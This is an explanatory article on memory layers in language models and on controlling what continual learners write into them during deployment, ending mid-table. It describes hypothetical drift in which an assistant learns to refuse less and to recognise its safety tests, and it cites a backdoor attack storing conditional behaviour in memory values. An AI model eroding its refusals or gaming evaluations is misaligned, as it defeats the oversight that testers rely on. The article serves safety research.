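# Gating and auditing what continual learners may write into memory layers

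## What are memory layers, and why limit what they learn after release?

A memory layer is a part of a neural network that stores information in a large table and reads only a few of the table's entries for each input. Each entry, or slot, holds a vector, which is a list of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers first added these tables to language models so that the models could store more without doing much more arithmetic per word. The design could also let a model keep learning after release. If the developer allowed only the slots to change, the backbone, meaning every parameter outside the memory layers, would stay exactly as it was when the developer tested it. The model might then gain knowledge while keeping its values and habits, but that depends on how the tables work and what the developer allows into them.

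### From feed-forward layers to slots

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take in the noun to which "it" refers. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. In its basic form it takes a token's vector $x$ and computes

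$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of trained numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. One can think of the rows of $W_1$ as patterns. The layer compares $x$ with all of them, $\sigma$ damps the poor matches, and $W_2$ turns the remaining matches into a new vector, which the block adds to $x$.

Every number in both matrices takes part in the computation for every token. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ties storage to computation. To store more facts, such as birthdays and capital cities, a model needs bigger matrices, which add computation for every token, including the many unrelated to those facts.

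In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) replaced the feed-forward layer in a few blocks with a memory layer. They compare the memory layer to a feed-forward layer with a very large hidden layer, nearly all of which is inactive at any moment. Designers can also keep the feed-forward layer and insert the memory layer between blocks.

The lookup runs as follows. The layer computes a query vector $q$ from the token's vector, often with a single matrix multiplication. Each slot $i$ has a trained key $K_i$ and a trained value $V_i$. The dot product $K_i \cdot q$ scores how well the slot matches the query, and the layer keeps only the $k$ slots with the highest scores. A softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer sums the values with those weights:

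$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_i\,(K_i \cdot q), \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{K_i \cdot q}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{K_j \cdot q}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i V_i$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the two best slots score 2 and 1. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so $y$ is 73% of the first value vector plus 27% of the second, and the other slots contribute nothing.

Berges and colleagues, who work at Meta, added a gate, which scales the result according to the input:

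$$\text{output} = B\,\big(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(A x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two more trained matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the gate depends on $x$, the same slot can contribute a lot in one context and very little in another.

Lample and colleagues gave the layer 262,144 slots in their main experiments and used four independent queries per token, which each picked 32 slots. One token therefore reads at most 128 slots, or about 0.05% of the table. During training, an example adjusts only the slots it reads.

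This sparsity makes the tables attractive for later learning. A write is a change to slot values after release. If the model reads none of the changed slots while processing a text, its computation on that text is exactly the same as before the write. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the shared matrices on new data, offers no such guarantee. However, slots have no labels, so to learn which texts make the model read a given slot in this kind of layer, someone has to run texts through the model and record which slots it reads.

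### Finding one slot in a million

Comparing a query with a million keys at every token would take more computation than the feed-forward layer the table replaced. Lample and colleagues avoid this with product keys. The layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and each pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second counts as a full key. That gives 1,024 × 1,024, or 1,048,576, keys without writing them out in full.

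The search splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$. For the key made of half-keys $c_i$ and $c'_j$, the score is a plain sum:

$$K_{ij} \cdot q = c_i \cdot q_1 + c'_j \cdot q_2$$

The layer scores $q_1$ against the first list and keeps the best $k$, does the same with $q_2$ and the second list, then adds up the scores for the $k \times k$ possible pairings and keeps the best $k$ of those. These are also the best $k$ of all the full keys. If a first half $c_i$ is not in the top $k$ of its list, then $k$ other first halves score higher, and each of them, joined to the same second half, makes a higher-scoring full key. No key containing $c_i$ can then be among the best $k$ overall. For $N$ slots, the work falls from $N$ key comparisons to about $\sqrt{N} + k^2$. With a million slots and a small $k$, Lample and colleagues estimate a reduction of about a thousandfold.

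Each half-key belongs to 1,024 slots, so changing one half-key changes the addresses of all those slots. Values aren't shared between slots this way, which is a good reason to write only to values.

Berges and colleagues scaled this design to 64 million slots, or 128 billion memory parameters, attached to a base model of only 1.3 billion parameters. The gains were largest on questions of fact. With a base model of 373 million parameters and about a million slots, the gated version raised the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 17.7 to 28.1, and the score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, from 67.5 to 71.2. Three memory layers worked better than one, but replacing more feed-forward layers than that made the model worse. All three layers share one table, so a write to a single slot can act at three depths of the network.

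### N-gram memory and the models that ship with it

The memory layers that have reached large released models instead use n-gram memory, in which the input tokens determine the slots without a query or search. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, the n-gram memory module that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses.

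When the model reaches "France" in the phrase "the capital of France", Engram forms the n-grams that end there, such as "of France" and "capital of France", up to a set length (for simplicity, each word here is one token). Before this step, it merges tokens that differ only in minor ways, such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a number in a given range, then converts each n-gram into a row number in a table. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a row. Engram therefore keeps several tables with different hash functions for each n-gram length, since two n-grams that collide in one table will seldom collide in all of them. It joins the rows it finds into one long vector $e_t$.

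That vector depends only on the last few tokens and ignores the rest of the text. A gate corrects for this. Let $h_t$ be the backbone's current vector for the position, which has already taken in the wider context through attention. Engram computes

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, $W_K$ is a trained matrix and $d$ is the vector's length. The module then takes $\alpha_t W_V e_t$, with a second trained matrix $W_V$, smooths it over neighbouring positions, and adds it to the backbone's vector. When the stored entry fits the context, $\alpha_t$ is close to one. When it clashes, because of a hash collision or a word with two meanings, $\alpha_t$ drops towards zero and little of the entry gets through.

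A trained-key layer chooses slots by what the network has computed about the text so far, so two phrasings of one question may well lead to the same slots. N-gram memory chooses rows by the wording itself. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for changing facts through n-gram tables, lists three problems this causes. An update made under one phrasing may not show up under another, because the second phrasing reads different rows. Two new facts may need opposite changes to a row they share. Many unrelated texts read the rows for short or common n-grams, so a change to those rows spreads to those texts. However, an auditor can work out which rows a text reads from its tokens alone, without running the model.

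Cai and colleagues name two models with n-gram memory, and the developers' own documents confirm this. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion backbone parameters and 196 billion Engram parameters, with the Engram parameters split between two modules. Each module covers n-grams of two, three and four tokens, with eight tables per length and about 16 million rows per table. Together the modules have 48 tables and about 770 million rows, and the model reads 48 rows per token. The other model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a main model of 125 billion parameters and a single n-gram layer with 51 billion more. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running open models, describes the layer as a store of extra representations for common phrases and local patterns.

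These tables may do more than the word "memory" suggests. When the Qwen Team added one n-gram layer to a smaller test model, its score rose by 1.9 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and by 4.8 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. But when DeepSeek switched Engram off in a finished model, scores fell most on factual questions.

Neither developer appears to write to these tables while the model serves users. Both describe serving as reading from the tables. The tokens determine the row numbers in advance, so the system can fetch rows from the host computer's ordinary memory while the first layers are still running. As of December 2026, no developer seems to have announced a released model that changes its memory layers in deployment. Writing to n-gram memory is so far only a research topic, and a new one. Earlier studies used these tables to enlarge models, personalise them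 or adapt them to a particular field, and Cai and colleagues call their use for updating facts largely unexplored. However, DeepSeek offers the parameters of V4.1-Flash for download, so anyone with enough hardware can change its slots without asking DeepSeek.

### Why tests go stale when a model keeps learning

Continual learning is learning that happens during deployment and persists. A continual learner finishes a conversation with changed parameters, or some other lasting change, that it carries into the next one. A chatbot that reads an uploaded file or retrieves a note about the user uses that information only temporarily, and its parameters stay the same.

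The classic technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. It happens because a network spreads each ability over many shared parameters, and training changes those parameters to fit the new data without protecting the earlier abilities. Memory layers may reduce forgetting, because a write that changes few slots is less likely to damage anything else. Sparse memory finetuning builds on this by training only the slots that the new data uses heavily and other text seldom uses.

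Forgetting is also a safety problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that a model's learned refusal of dangerous requests is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. Further learning that can erase old skills can therefore also erase those refusals.

Developers currently train a model, freeze it, test it and release it. A government institute that checks whether the model will help someone build a biological weapon is therefore testing the same model the public will use, and its findings hold until the next version. Once a model learns in use, it gradually diverges from the one the institute tested, so the findings may no longer apply to it.

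The Oxford piece illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals who need the code for authorised testing, and many are telling the truth. If CodeBot's updates favour whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually have good reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, without anyone having attacked it. In a second version of the story, CodeBot learns how to exploit security holes from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so the earlier finding that its abilities were limited no longer holds. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because a model that learns from its interactions can also learn from the tests, including how to recognise them.

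CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the piece includes no measurements of how fast such drift would happen. Its argument does not need them, because a test result for one set of parameters does not automatically apply to another. How much carries over has to be measured, and presumably depends on how the parameters changed. The Initiative suggests remedies including a limit on how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, a log of what it has learned, and a structural separation between stable components, which hold safety behaviour, and plastic ones, which learn. A frozen backbone with writable memory layers looks like a ready-made version of that separation.

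Freezing the backbone's parameters does not freeze the model's behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the memory slots. The memory layer adds its output to the same stream of vectors from which the backbone computes everything that follows, including refusals. Separating the slots from the backbone therefore protects the model's conduct only if the writes contain nothing but facts.

### Facts and dispositions

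Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the subject is Alex, the relation is employment, and an edit changes the object from Lab M to Lab N. Such a fact is a statement about the world that can be true or false. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering users. It is not true or false, and one finds out whether a model has it by watching what the model does across many situations.

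"Alex works at Lab N" is plainly a fact, and "Give way whenever a user objects to a refusal" is plainly a disposition, written as an instruction. Other sentences are harder to sort. "Users who object to a refusal and say that they are security professionals are usually telling the truth" is a statement about the world, and in CodeBot's case it may even be correct. But it is also more or less the lesson that weakened CodeBot's refusals, and a checker that tests only whether a sentence is a well-supported factual claim would approve it.

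The grammar of a sentence therefore does not determine what a model will learn from it. Most facts probably have little effect on how a model behaves, and learning about Alex's new job is unlikely to make an assistant more servile. Information about users, about rules and their enforcement, or about the model itself is more difficult, because a competent assistant is supposed to act on it. An assistant that learned of a drug's newly discovered side effect and kept recommending the drug as before would be a poor one. The aim is to let beliefs change what the model does in particular cases while its standing values and habits stay the same. This distinction is harder to draw than one between two kinds of sentence.

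### Bounded and legible, or neither

The third post in the 2026 sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that all the dangers it describes are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque. An update process is unbounded if it can move the model arbitrarily far from the version that was tested, and opaque if people cannot read what the model has learned.

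The first danger is that developers lose control over what the model generalises from its data. They can choose training material carefully, but a deployed model learns from whatever its job supplies, and the job may reward the wrong things. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their hours. A second danger is that a model may reflect on its goals, reduce them to a simpler principle, and keep the conclusion. A third is that values may spread between copies of a model that share one memory. In each case, legible updates let a monitor look for a changed goal in a text file and let a developer delete the entry. Bounded updates limit the damage if the monitor misses the change.

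Continual learning also removes what the post calls the last-mover advantage of safety measures. Until now, developers have done safety training and testing last, so no later learning could undo that work. A continual learner can learn in deployment what the developer kept out of its original training data. A patient adversary can also feed it harmful material in pieces that each look harmless, and a filter that checks each piece separately may miss the pattern. The post notes that if the model stores what it has learned as text, a filter can examine the stored text as well as the model's inputs.

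The post treats boundedness and legibility as matters of degree, and memory layers fall somewhere in the middle on both. A write changes a known set of slots, and a developer who saved the old values can restore them exactly. This is a substantial advantage, but limiting the number of slots only limits where the change happens. Unless the developer also caps the size of each change, a value vector can move any distance, and even small changes add up over many writes. The post's bound is on how far the model moves from what the testers saw, and a count of slots does not measure that. A slot's new value is also hard to interpret because it is a row of numbers. A log can record which slots changed, when, and from which document, but not what the numbers mean. Plain text memories are more legible, but a model can learn somewhat less from them.

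According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model with unbounded, opaque updates, but open-source developers will probably do so once continual learning is common, which could push companies to follow. Another objection to limits is that they could reduce capability. Steven Byrnes, a researcher quoted in the post, argues that inventing whole new fields of knowledge would require continually changing a model's weights, though he doubts that language models could do it even then. If he is right that weight changes are necessary, tight limits will reduce performance most on the problems where people most want help.

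### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can control what is written to memory slots at three points. Before the write, a write-time gate can check the incoming material and admit, alter or block it. During the write, a slot-selection rule can restrict which slots may change, usually by comparing the new data with a background corpus, a body of reference text whose slots the rule tries to leave alone. After the write, auditors can inspect the changed slots, rerun the behavioural tests, or try slot ablation, which means switching a slot off or restoring its earlier value to see what difference it makes. These controls guard against different failures. A gate doesn't check what the model learns from the material it admits, a selection rule doesn't control what is written in the slots it allows to change, and an audit covers only the situations the auditors think to try. No published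 system appears to combine all three, so the evidence for each comes from separate experiments, many of them designed to answer other questions. Those experiments are also split between the trained-key layers of Meta's research models and the n-gram tables that DeepSeek and Qwen have released, and a result for one design may not hold for the other.

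## Do memory layers hold behaviour as well as facts?

Freezing the backbone protects a model's values only if the memory slots cannot store dispositions. There is good evidence that the slots mostly store facts, but much of it comes from slots filled during ordinary pre-training. Other kinds of training might fill them with something other than facts.

### Switching the memory off

To test what DeepSeek's Engram modules contribute, Cheng and colleagues suppressed their output in a trained model and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the question comes with a passage containing the answer. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge, while reading a passage depends mostly on the backbone's attention. Li (2026),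 in *User as Engram*, found the same pattern in much smaller models, but the effect was about a tenth as large.

Cheng and colleagues point out a weakness in this test. The modules were on throughout training, so the backbone never learned to work without them. Suppressing them removes whatever the tables stored, but it also leaves the model running on unfamiliar internal values, which could lower its scores even if the tables stored nothing useful. Cheng and colleagues expect this mismatch to add noise on complex tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on the two groups of tests at the extremes.

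Such a collapse can happen even when the network depends little on what the tables store. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, built Engram modules into a model that generates pictures piece by piece. Switching the modules off ruined the pictures, raising the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 4.89 to 115. But when they trained a model from scratch with a fixed table of random noise, its FID was only 0.10 worse than with a learned table, so the network depended far more on the pathway than on anything stored there.

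Language may be different, and the damage in DeepSeek's test was selective. If suppression had just confused the network, reading comprehension should have suffered much more than it did. The tables probably hold most of that model's facts, but this is a result of how it was trained, and facts can be stored elsewhere. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same total size on the same data without Engram, and it scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the 27-billion-parameter Engram model. A drop to 29% of its score would leave the Engram model at about 15. A backbone can evidently store these facts when it has no table, and training moves many of them into the table when there is one. It is an open question what else training might move there.

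Neither group of benchmarks helps answer this question, because neither measures dispositions. One measures recall and the other measures the use of a passage, so the scores don't show whether the model flattered people more, or refused less, with its memory switched off. Cheng and colleagues also don't describe training this model as an assistant, so it may have had few such habits to lose. A more informative experiment would suppress the memory tables of a model trained as an assistant and rerun its behavioural tests.

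### Effects beyond recall

Even in DeepSeek's own comparison, Engram's benefits went well beyond factual recall. Adding it raised scores by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall, but by 5.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.0 on the programming test HumanEval. Cheng and colleagues explain that a plain transformer uses its early layers to piece together familiar names. Given "Diana, Princess of Wales", a network in an earlier study first represented only the country of Wales and took about six layers to represent the person. A lookup provides a ready-made entry, which frees those layers for other work. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

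The gates open widely at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of "By the way", which contains no fact about the world. There the model presumably stores something about how people write, such as what tends to follow the phrase, which is closer to a habit than to knowledge.

Memory can also lower a model's scores. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added Engram-style memory to two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on biology laboratory protocols and chemistry problems about molecules. They first ran the models without memory and grouped the questions by whether the model got the final answer wrong, made a faulty step, or gave different answers on repeated attempts. With memory on, scores rose by 2.09 and 1.82 percentage points in the biology groups sorted by consistency but fell by 4.45 and 3.81 in the matching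 chemistry groups. Chemistry questions on which the model had reasoned badly without memory gained 4.71 points. Some chemistry scores had a spread of about ten points across repeated runs, so the exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight.

Bi and colleagues think that a retrieved entry can supply a missing association in one case and suggest a misleading shortcut in another, derailing reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded. The best place to add memory to the network also depended on the task. The last layers worked best for spotting errors in a protocol and the middle layers for answering questions about it, but the model was best at putting the protocol's steps in order when it had no memory.

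A more reliable result comes from combining memory with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices acting on every input. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 60% of questions about protocols correctly with memory alone and 60% with LoRA alone, but only 39% with both. These results all concern competence, and a model that gets a protocol wrong has not changed its values. But an auditor who had checked the memory and the fine-tuning separately would have missed the drop, and there is no obvious reason why separate checks would predict changes in behaviour any better.

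### Writing one person's facts

A developer who writes to slots after release can choose what goes into them, and Li's work on personalisation tests this on a small scale. In Li's example, an imaginary user named Maya has told her assistant that her cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez and that she is allergic to penicillin. Li aims to store such facts separately for each user by changing a few rows of an n-gram table, without changing the backbone. Li found no public model with trained Engram tables, so he trained four, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters.

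To store the cardiologist's name, the method finds the rows that the model reads at the end of a phrase such as "my cardiologist is" and adjusts their values until the model continues with "Vasquez". In a check on 16 facts, the model's internal state at every other position in the sentence stayed bit-for-bit identical. On unrelated text, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.00005 bits per byte after the writes to the table. When Li stored the same kind of facts with a separate LoRA for each user, the loss rose by 1.784 bits per byte, more than tripling.

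The model reasoned poorly from facts written into the table rows. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model answered correctly 90.6% of the time when the question happened to end in the same words as the second stored fact, but only 12.9% of the time when it had to combine the two facts. Li therefore keeps each user's facts in table rows and puts the general skill of reasoning from such facts into one LoRA that all users share. With both, the model answered 44% of indirect questions correctly, against 23% with the rows alone.

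Li wrote only facts to the table, so its rows had little chance to hold anything else, which may explain why facts and skills look cleanly separated. The method writes a tendency to produce "Vasquez" after certain words. If Maya's question ends in other words, the stored name has no effect unless someone has written it under those words too. The write is therefore more like a very small disposition to say something than a statement that can be true or false, such as "Maya's cardiologist is Vasquez". The same procedure would presumably work just as well for the first word of a compliment.

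### What the lookup allows

Both kinds of memory layer can hold behaviour as well as facts because they end by adding a vector to the backbone's own, and that vector doesn't have to encode a fact or anything else a person could put into a sentence. The hash or the query only determines which slots to fetch. Training shapes the vector into whatever lowers the training loss.

Researchers have found traces of dispositions in the same stream of vectors. Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal state (cited in Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*). *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a "preference vector" that tracks what a model prefers in its default role as an assistant. When the model played other characters, the same vector predicted its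 preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did. If a model represents preferences as vectors in this stream, and slots add vectors to the stream, a slot could in principle hold part of a preference.

The gate does not prevent this. Its setting depends partly on the stored rows, so a write can change how far the gate opens as well as what passes through it. When Li wrote facts into the largest model, the gate at the relevant phrase went from 0.02 to 0.99. This kind of gate screens out entries that fit the context badly, so it may let through an unwelcome entry that fits well.

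The depth of the memory layer also matters. When Li wrote the same facts into the earlier of a model's two lookups, recall fell from perfect to about a quarter, because all the later layers reworked the change. A late slot can push the model almost directly towards a particular word, whereas an early one changes the input that the rest of the network uses to compute its answer, so its effects are harder to predict for anyone writing to it or checking it.

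How often the model reads a slot limits what behaviour the slot can hold. A row of an n-gram table acts only where its few tokens occur, whereas a disposition has to show up across many situations and wordings. Writing to the rows for a rare phrase should therefore produce only a narrow habit. Rows for common phrases are read much more often, but changing them would disturb a lot of ordinary text and should be easier to notice. Trained-key layers may be less restrictive because they do not match exact wording. One slot could perhaps respond to a type of situation, such as a user complaining, however the complaint is worded. This is an inference from the design, since the memory experiments described here all used n-gram tables.

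### Learning a task through memory

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, come closer to testing whether memory can carry behaviour. They attached n-gram memory to frozen Qwen models that had none and trained it on small sets of medical exam questions and of news items to sort by topic. Accuracy improved on both tasks. The medical questions call for knowledge, but the smaller model already sorted about 85% of the news items correctly before this training. It therefore more likely learned from the thousand sorted items how to do the task as the examples do it than what sport or business is. However, Hou and Wang trained the gates and the projection matrices along with the table, so the experiment does not test writing to slots alone.

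They also checked whether the news-trained memory had effects outside its subject. Attaching it barely moved accuracy on medical questions, from 53.65% to 53.60%, but the model changed its answer on 7.55% of them. About half of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one and the rest did the reverse, so an audit that tracked only accuracy would have missed them. The vectors responsible were on average less than a thousandth of the length of the backbone's own.

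### Dispositions in ordinary weights

Freezing the backbone might still block a broad change of character, if such a change requires altering the backbone. Orgad and colleagues offer some support for this. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely. Before fine-tuning, they estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the model's ability to produce misaligned answers. They then zeroed the weights with the largest estimated effects, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or material about extreme sports. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved much less outside it. In most cases, zeroing weights chosen using one subject also reduced the wider misbehaviour caused by training on another.

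These were ordinary attention and feed-forward weights in models without memory layers, so the study doesn't show whether memory slots could have the same role. Its result can be used to argue for or against relying on a frozen backbone. If misbehaviour spreads only through changes to those shared weights, freezing them would stop it. But Orgad and colleagues removed the weights, whereas freezing leaves them working, so a vector from a memory layer could still activate them.

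The small size of a write to a memory layer is no evidence that it contains only facts. Assuming otherwise makes memory layers look safer than they are, because it treats facts as local and values as spread through the whole network. In ordinary weights, Orgad and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters sharply reduced the models' ability to produce harmful answers, with limited damage elsewhere, but the same method failed to separate factual knowledge from the models' other abilities.

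*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an attack, shows directly that memory values can hold conditional behaviour while the backbone is unchanged. In a small test model, restoring the original values nearly eliminates that behaviour.

In experiments so far, these layers have mostly learned facts, but they can store new dispositions just as readily. Keeping those dispositions out therefore requires control over what is written to the layers.

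## How do slot-selection rules decide what a write may change?

When a model trains on a new document, the text determines which slots the model reads, and so which slots training could change. A developer would not want to change all of them, because a batch of 64 short sentences can make half a million reads, many of them from slots that quite different texts also use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained every slot that a batch reads, and the model still forgot earlier knowledge. They suspect that some slots are used for general purposes, such as helping to predict grammar. A slot-selection rule tries to separate those slots from the ones that matter only to the new material.

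### Scoring slots against a background corpus

Lin and colleagues borrow their rule from document search. To find out what a document is about, search engines have long used TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's share of the document by a factor that shrinks as more of the other documents contain the word. This keeps words like "the" from coming out near the top, as they would in a simple count. Sparse memory finetuning applies the same score to slots instead of words, and to a batch of training text instead of a document.

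The background corpus consists of 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large public collection of web text. Before any writing starts, the developer runs these batches through the model and records which slots each one reads. The record stays the same during later training, so the developer can store it with the model. For each new batch, the training program then counts the reads and gives every slot $i$ the score

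$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_{j} c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B| + 1}{n_B(i) + 1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n_B(i)$ is the number of background batches that read the slot at least once.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot A accounts for 200 of them and appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches, so it scores 0.02 × ln(1001/901), or about 0.002. Slot B accounts for 60 reads and appears in 2 background batches, so it scores 0.006 × ln(1001/3), or about 0.035. Because B's TF-IDF score is about 17 times as high as A's, the program trains B and leaves A unchanged, even though a ranking by raw counts would put A first.

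However, A is protected only if at least $t$ other slots score higher, because the program trains the $t$ slots with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. A large enough $t$ would include A.

Training changes only the value vectors of the selected slots. The keys and the backbone stay frozen. The model still reads every slot as usual when it makes its predictions, and the program blocks the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust each number, from reaching the values of unselected slots. It does this by replacing the table $V$ with

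$$\tilde V = mV + \mathrm{sg}(V) - \mathrm{sg}(mV)$$

where $m$ is 1 for selected slots and 0 for the rest, and $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant. The last two terms make $\tilde V$ numerically equal to $V$, so predictions do not change, but the gradient can pass only through the first term.

The optimiser can still change a slot whose gradient is blocked. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of past gradients, so a slot selected in one batch can keep changing after later batches exclude it. AdamW also shrinks parameters slightly at every step. Lin and colleagues found that such features interacted with sparse training in unexpected ways. They switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, which changes each parameter only by its current gradient, and forgetting fell further. A developer who treats the selection rule as a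 safety control would also have to check whether the optimiser changes slots that the rule excluded.

### Learning a thousand facts

The main experiments used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of a million slots replaced the feed-forward layer in the twelfth of 22 blocks. Four query heads each read 32 slots, for a total of 128 reads per token. The paper gives this total as 1,024 at one point, which is an arithmetic slip.

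In the first experiment, the model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another. Each batch contained many paraphrases of a single fact, and such narrow data are hard for ordinary fine-tuning. Sparse memory finetuning trained 500 slots per batch. To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, and scored its answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers. F1 fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

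These percentages are relative to low starting scores. LoRA and full fine-tuning started from a model that seems to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, and the memory model, which had its own pre-training, started somewhat higher. The gap between the methods is too large for the starting scores to explain, and the change of optimiser doesn't explain it either. When Lin and colleagues trained LoRA with stochastic gradient descent, its best F1 on the new facts was 0.58, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.09. Sparse memory finetuning passed 0.7 on the new facts.

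The second experiment used 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia articles behind 100 questions in SimpleQA, another factual test. Each batch held machine-written variations on one passage. Because a passage contains more information than a single fact, the program trained 10,000 slots at a time. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the memory method on the new questions, but they caused much more forgetting.

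Three further comparisons show which parts of the rule matter. Ranking slots by raw counts, with $t$ at 500, taught the model about as much but caused more forgetting. With $t$ at 50, the raw-count ranking fell further behind on both new and old facts. This makes sense because two rankings that each select nearly every slot must select nearly the same ones, whereas with a small budget, a poorly chosen slot takes the place of a useful one. Training only the top-ranked slots taught the model about as much as training all the slots the batch read, with less damage.

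The choice of background corpus also mattered. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA training questions themselves as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because that corpus didn't identify the slots used for other subjects. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as web text, as expected, since it was also the test of forgetting. A developer can therefore choose, at least roughly, which abilities to protect. Lin and colleagues caution, however, that the rule mainly protects slots that *many* background batches read, so a slot that only a few NaturalQuestions items use gets little protection. They suggest that fully preserving question answering might require giving more weight to any slot that any such question uses.

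The slot budget also applies to each step separately, so a thousand steps at 500 slots each could change 500,000 slots, about half the table, if every batch selected different ones. The rule does not limit how much a value may change.

### A second rule and a harder comparison

Four researchers at the University of Michigan have since rebuilt the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model that had no memory layers. In the first of two papers, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers, trained the new layers on general conversations until the model worked again, and then taught it facts. They also proposed a different score, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

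$$\text{score}_{\mathrm{KL}}(i) = p_{\text{batch}}(i)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{bg}}(i)}$$

Here $p_{\text{batch}}(i)$ is slot $i$'s share of the reads in the new batch and $p_{\text{bg}}(i)$ is its share of background use. The first paper estimated background use from the number of batches that read a slot, as TF-IDF does. The second paper counted individual reads instead, which makes the KL score easier to tell apart from TF-IDF, because only the KL score then depends on the total number of background reads a slot receives.

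Slot A appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches, but suppose each of those batches reads it only a few times, so that it makes up 0.1% of all background reads. Its share in the new batch is 2%, twenty times as high, so its KL score is 0.02 × ln 20, or about 0.060. If slot B makes up one in a million background reads, its KL score is about 0.052. The KL rule would therefore rank A above B, even though nearly every kind of text reads A.

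Goyal and colleagues found that the TF-IDF rule better preserved performance on NaturalQuestions when the model learned TriviaQA facts, while the KL rule gave more stable results when it learned SimpleQA. These results are weak grounds for preferring either rule, because the paper presents them only as curves and the model was about a third the size of Lin's.

In the second paper, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison. They trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four options per question. This time they kept the original feed-forward layers and added the memory's output to the layers' output. Replacing the layers, as in the first paper, damaged the model and barely improved its exam score. They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA and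 by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
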